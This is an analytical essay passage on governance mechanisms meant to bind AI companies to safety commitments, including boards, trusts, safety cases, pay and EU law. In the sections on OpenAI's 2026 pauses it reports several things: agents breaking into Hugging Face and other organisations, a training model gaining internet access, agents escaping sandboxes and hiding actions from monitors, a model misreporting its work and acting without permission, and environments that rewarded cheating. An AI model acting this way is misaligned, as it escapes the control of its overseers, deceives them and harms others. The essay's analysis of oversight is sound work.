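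Government employees are harder to fire than AI researchers and have no shares to lose, so the figures may not carry over. But the finding about action suggests that staff can stop raising concerns even when a company punishes no one. If the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring really were told that the tests had to move fast, they and anyone they told had a reason not to speak up next time. A developer could measure this cheaply with an anonymous survey, run by an outsider, that asked staff whether they knew whom to tell about a broken promise, whether they had ever kept quiet about one, and what happened the last time someone spoke up. The board should see the answers before the managers do.

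## What can bind leaders and staff over the years

Employees who speak up can expose a broken promise, but they can't stop their leaders from rewriting it. The chief executive in the January example dropped her promised pause because keeping it would have cost the company $600 million and breaking it only $200 million. A commitment is credible if the person who made it would lose a lot by abandoning it or can't abandon it. Hers would have been credible if breaking it had cost more than $600 million, or if someone else had had the power to decide.

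A leader can gain from giving up the power to break her word. In 1672 Charles II of England suspended payment on much of the Crown's debt. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that after the revolution of 1688 Parliament controlled taxes and borrowing, so kings could no longer do this alone and people became more willing to lend. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government wanted the money for war with France, but that doesn't explain why lenders supplied it. Other economic historians have questioned the argument, partly because the government went on paying high interest for decades.

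Four questions help to judge whether a mechanism could bind an AI company in a similar way. Can the company's leaders undo it alone? Does it change what staff are rewarded for? Does it use information from anyone other than the people being checked? Does a breach have consequences? A mechanism can do badly on one of these and still be useful. For example, a rule that leaders could cancel may still bind engineers while it is in force.

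### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Few boards have had more formal freedom to act, yet Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

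The four directors gave the public almost no examples of what Altman had concealed. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, another of the four and then OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of Sutskever's evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The directors therefore depended on Altman's subordinates even for their case against him. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review Altman's removal concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal.

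Three days after the dismissal, employees began signing a letter in which they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind.

Investors had been about to buy shares from employees at a valuation of $86 billion. An employee who hoped to sell $1 million of shares could have lost most of that if the company fell apart, so equity gave staff a strong reason to want Altman back. It is hard to say how much equity mattered, because many of them also admired him, the board had not explained itself, and once most of the company had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out.

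In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority over who ran OpenAI, while the staff and Microsoft had much of the real authority. The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. Three of the four directors lost their seats, so the attempt to hold a leader to account left them worse off than him. Before voting to dismiss a chief executive, a board probably needs evidence it can show to staff and a successor they would accept.

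### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first members (OpenAI, 2024). In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it was becoming an independent oversight committee chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Altman left the committee that month.

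Two state attorneys general then made the committee harder to dismantle. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and either attorney general could have fought the plan in court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose it because he had secured concessions, including on safety.

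The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that under the 2025 agreements the committee can stop the release of a new product. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two directors of the non-profit, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year, and OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security.

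That last rule is less strict than it sounds. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that an early release serves humanity by keeping a careless rival from taking the lead. It would be hard to prove in court that the director was really thinking about the share price. Most directors can also sit on both boards, so the people responsible for protecting the mission may have to overrule a plan they approved as directors of the company.

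Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer, because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had added safeguards. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it presented the decision as the company's own.

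An unused veto might be working well, because staff fix problems before the committee sees them, or it might be worthless. The committee could help outsiders tell which by publishing each year how many releases it reviewed, delayed and stopped. It could do this without naming models or revealing secrets.

The attorneys general lost their best bargaining position when the restructuring went through, but they can still sue. Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware's Kathleen Jennings as saying that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Bonta sued in November 2026, though apparently not over the 2025 agreement.

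### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it a more direct power, the right to elect a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The trustees hold no financial stake in the company. They chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

The trust also has a part in safety decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of developers' policies, reports that Anthropic's arrangements include escalating high-risk cases to the board and the trust. No public record shows the trustees stopping a release or removing a director over safety. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's promise to pause. The trustees did not prevent this, and it is not publicly known whether they wanted to.

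Anthropic's executives cannot abolish the trust alone, but its shareholders may be able to. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. If those terms remained in force after the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, investors who bought shares that month may now hold some of the votes.

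Independent trustees would also face the difficulty that OpenAI's directors failed to overcome in 2023. If they replaced the board and the new board dismissed a popular chief executive, thousands of employees with valuable shares would decide whether to stay. The trust has not been through such an open conflict, so its strength is largely unknown.

### Safety cases and vetoes

Boards and trusts act on a few large decisions, whereas rules built into the work can affect what staff do every day. The simplest such rule is a stop condition, for which leaders decide what would be too dangerous before a launch is at stake. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one for models with "Critical" capabilities, but the condition binds staff more tightly than leaders, because OpenAI lets its leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

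On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a more demanding rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The fullest account of the proposal is 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site. The training team would write the safety case. Someone from another team would look for flaws in it, estimate the risk separately and set out both in a dissent report, to which the training team would have to reply. The head of research for the run, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If a new flaw undermined the case, staff would have to begin pausing every run that relied on it.

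The dissent report addresses a weakness that other industries discovered through serious accidents. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. The contractor had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and its customer did not realise how much work was unfinished. A good dissenter would have noticed the unfinished entries but might have missed a hazard that nobody had listed. AI developers face more unlisted hazards because their systems are new.

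In some industries a company also has to persuade someone outside it. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator, who could refuse to accept them. Under OpenAI's plan, the final readers are three executives of OpenAI, the company that wants to train the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all.

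OpenAI's plan would let the Safety and Security Committee read the cases and give auditors enough access to check them. It also calls for tamper-proof records of what models do, which would let an overseer compare each case's argument with the evidence without asking the training team.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside the company or by customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. This limit matters because, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) puts it, a safety case covers a system only "in a given context". A model that is safe in a sealed training environment may not be safe once employees connect it to their email. In November OpenAI described safety reviews that a model must pass as it moves between stages, which would partly fill this gap.

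OpenAI began to apply the idea quickly. By 10 November, it required an approved safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent, and it had a central system for halting such work, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

OpenAI's leaders wrote these rules and can rewrite them. They could make that harder by adding the safety case requirement to the company's Frontier Governance Framework (2026). Skipping a safety case would then breach Californian law as well as company policy. The leaders could still amend the framework, but they would have to publish the amendment and their reasons.

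### Separate safety teams

A company can also take risk assessment away from the people who build and sell the product. The Columbia investigators proposed this for NASA, in the form of a technical authority with its own budget. OpenAI has had a team for catastrophic risks, Preparedness, since 2023, but the company's leaders have repeatedly rearranged it.

In July 2024 OpenAI moved the head of its Preparedness team, Aleksander Mądry, to other work. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI said then that it had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, and had spread the technical work over several teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July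 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

None of these changes proves that the work got worse. Spreading evaluators among other teams can give them better access to models. A chair who leaves after a year has less time to grow too comfortable with the people she checks, but also less time to learn where the problems are. A former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". Staff can't be expected to defend a promise they don't know about, and they may lose track of promises each time the organisation is restructured.

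### Pay tied to safety

The September guidelines would make safety part of the performance reviews of the senior people in charge of a training run, who would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this could help if somebody can measure safety work, because the reviews would reward a task that competes with faster training.

Other industries have found safety difficult to measure. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for its owner, Transocean. The next year Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, and it paid executives a safety bonus. The bonus was based on the rate and potential severity of incidents across the company, so it depended mostly on common, minor accidents, and a rare disaster barely affected it. After a public outcry,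 the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

Workers can also improve an accident rate by not reporting accidents. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found little research on whether safety rewards have this effect, although several experts told it that rewards for low injury rates may discourage reporting. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor (2019) found more encouraging evidence in large American companies that tied executives' pay to social and environmental goals. Afterwards, these companies cut their emissions and took on more social and environmental projects. But they chose this policy, so some might have improved without it. Emissions are also easier to count than near misses in an AI laboratory.

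An AI company that paid people for having few incidents would give them a reason to overlook some. It could instead reward results it can check in its logs, such as the share of severe alerts that staff answered in time. Leaders could still cancel the scheme at the next pay review.

### Enforcement by the European Union

Company leaders cannot repeal a law, though they can lobby against it. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3 percent of its worldwide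 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. The chief executive in the January example gained $400 million by breaking her promise, so a chance of more than about 27 percent of paying that fine would have outweighed her gain. If her company's turnover were $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, and the fine would not have changed her decision even if she were certain to pay it. An order to withdraw the model from Europe might frighten her more, because she would lose the sales she broke her promise to get.

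The Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before the developer puts it on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. When a chief executive uses a speech or blog post to promise more than the law requires, the Act does not make that promise binding. By December 2026, the Commission had held its powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how forcefully it will use them.

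The table applies the four questions to each mechanism. It also includes the American stockpile stewardship programme for comparison, because it helped a limit last for three decades.

| Mechanism | Can leaders undo it alone? | Does it change staff's rewards? | Does it use outside information? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | No, but staff and Microsoft reversed its decision | No | Very little | The leader's job, for five days |
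| OpenAI's safety committee since 2025 | Not easily, as Delaware must have notice | No | Some, from outside evaluators | Possibly a stopped release or a lawsuit |
| Anthropic's trust | No, but shareholders may be able to | No | Unclear | Possibly new directors |
| Stop conditions in a safety framework | Yes, if they publish the change | Slightly | Seldom | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
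| Safety cases with vetoes | Yes | Yes, if performance reviews count them | Some, if auditors get access | A paused run |
| Separate safety team | Yes | Only for its members | No | Nothing by itself |
| Safety-linked pay | Yes | Yes | Only if outsiders check the measure | Part of a bonus |
| EU law | No | Not directly | Yes | Up to 3 percent of turnover, or loss of the market |
| Stockpile stewardship | No, as Congress pays for it | Yes | Yes, from seismometers abroad | A public dispute with Congress and other countries |

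Few mechanisms both affect staff's rewards and are hard for leaders to undo. A developer could combine the two features by making a safety case a legal duty and making the quality of that case part of a manager's performance review.

### Why OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI stopped valuable work several times in 2026, before most of these mechanisms had been tried. After the Hugging Face attack, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.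 On 20 September, when a model in training got limited internet access, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Later that month, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Rules explain part of this. Altman said the August pause followed from a commitment to step in when models' capabilities outrun the company's ability to keep them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. That commitment is too vague to have set the pause's length at two weeks. Rules played a clearer part in the case of Astra. OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might have "Critical" hacking abilities and applied its strictest security to all work on it, and much of that work was still on hold on 18 August. The framework had called for safeguards at that level since 2025, before anyone knew which model would reach it.

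Public pressure was intense by then, since Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and more than a thousand AI employees had called for a slower pace. Such pressure explains the September pause less well, because OpenAI stopped training on the day of the incident and told the public some days later. Its leaders may still have acted partly because they expected press coverage.

Fear of liability is another plausible reason for the September pause. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have a claim. But the best-known legal threats came too late to have started the pause. Mowshowitz recounts that Florida's attorney general asked a court on 28 September to halt the development of ChatGPT. California served its subpoena at the end of the month.

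A company whose agents break into its own systems also has a practical reason to fix the problem, whatever the public thinks. OpenAI held off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Customers would dislike both faults. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, and the company hopes to train later models from the same base.

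Anthropic's motives for restraint are similarly mixed. In the spring, it froze changes to its training environments, some of which rewarded cheating. The freeze also made commercial sense, because a model that learns to cheat is a worse product. The company also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. According to a report on proposals by OpenAI, Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, so the delay is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

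OpenAI's pauses have ended. The September one lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders had reason to think the pause was still in force. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape their sandboxes. Some got out and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

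METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore decided for itself when its repairs were good enough.

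The two training pauses whose length is known add up to 25 days. In the January example the rival was three months behind, so 25 days of pauses would have used up little more than a quarter of the lead. OpenAI did lose a release through its caution, and Mowshowitz thought this left Anthropic in a strong position. But none of these episodes shows what a company's leaders would do if safety required them to stop for six months while a rival overtook them.

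OpenAI wants to share that risk. At the end of November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies could pass these limits only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a gauge of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A rival could therefore pass a limit without anyone else being able to prove it.
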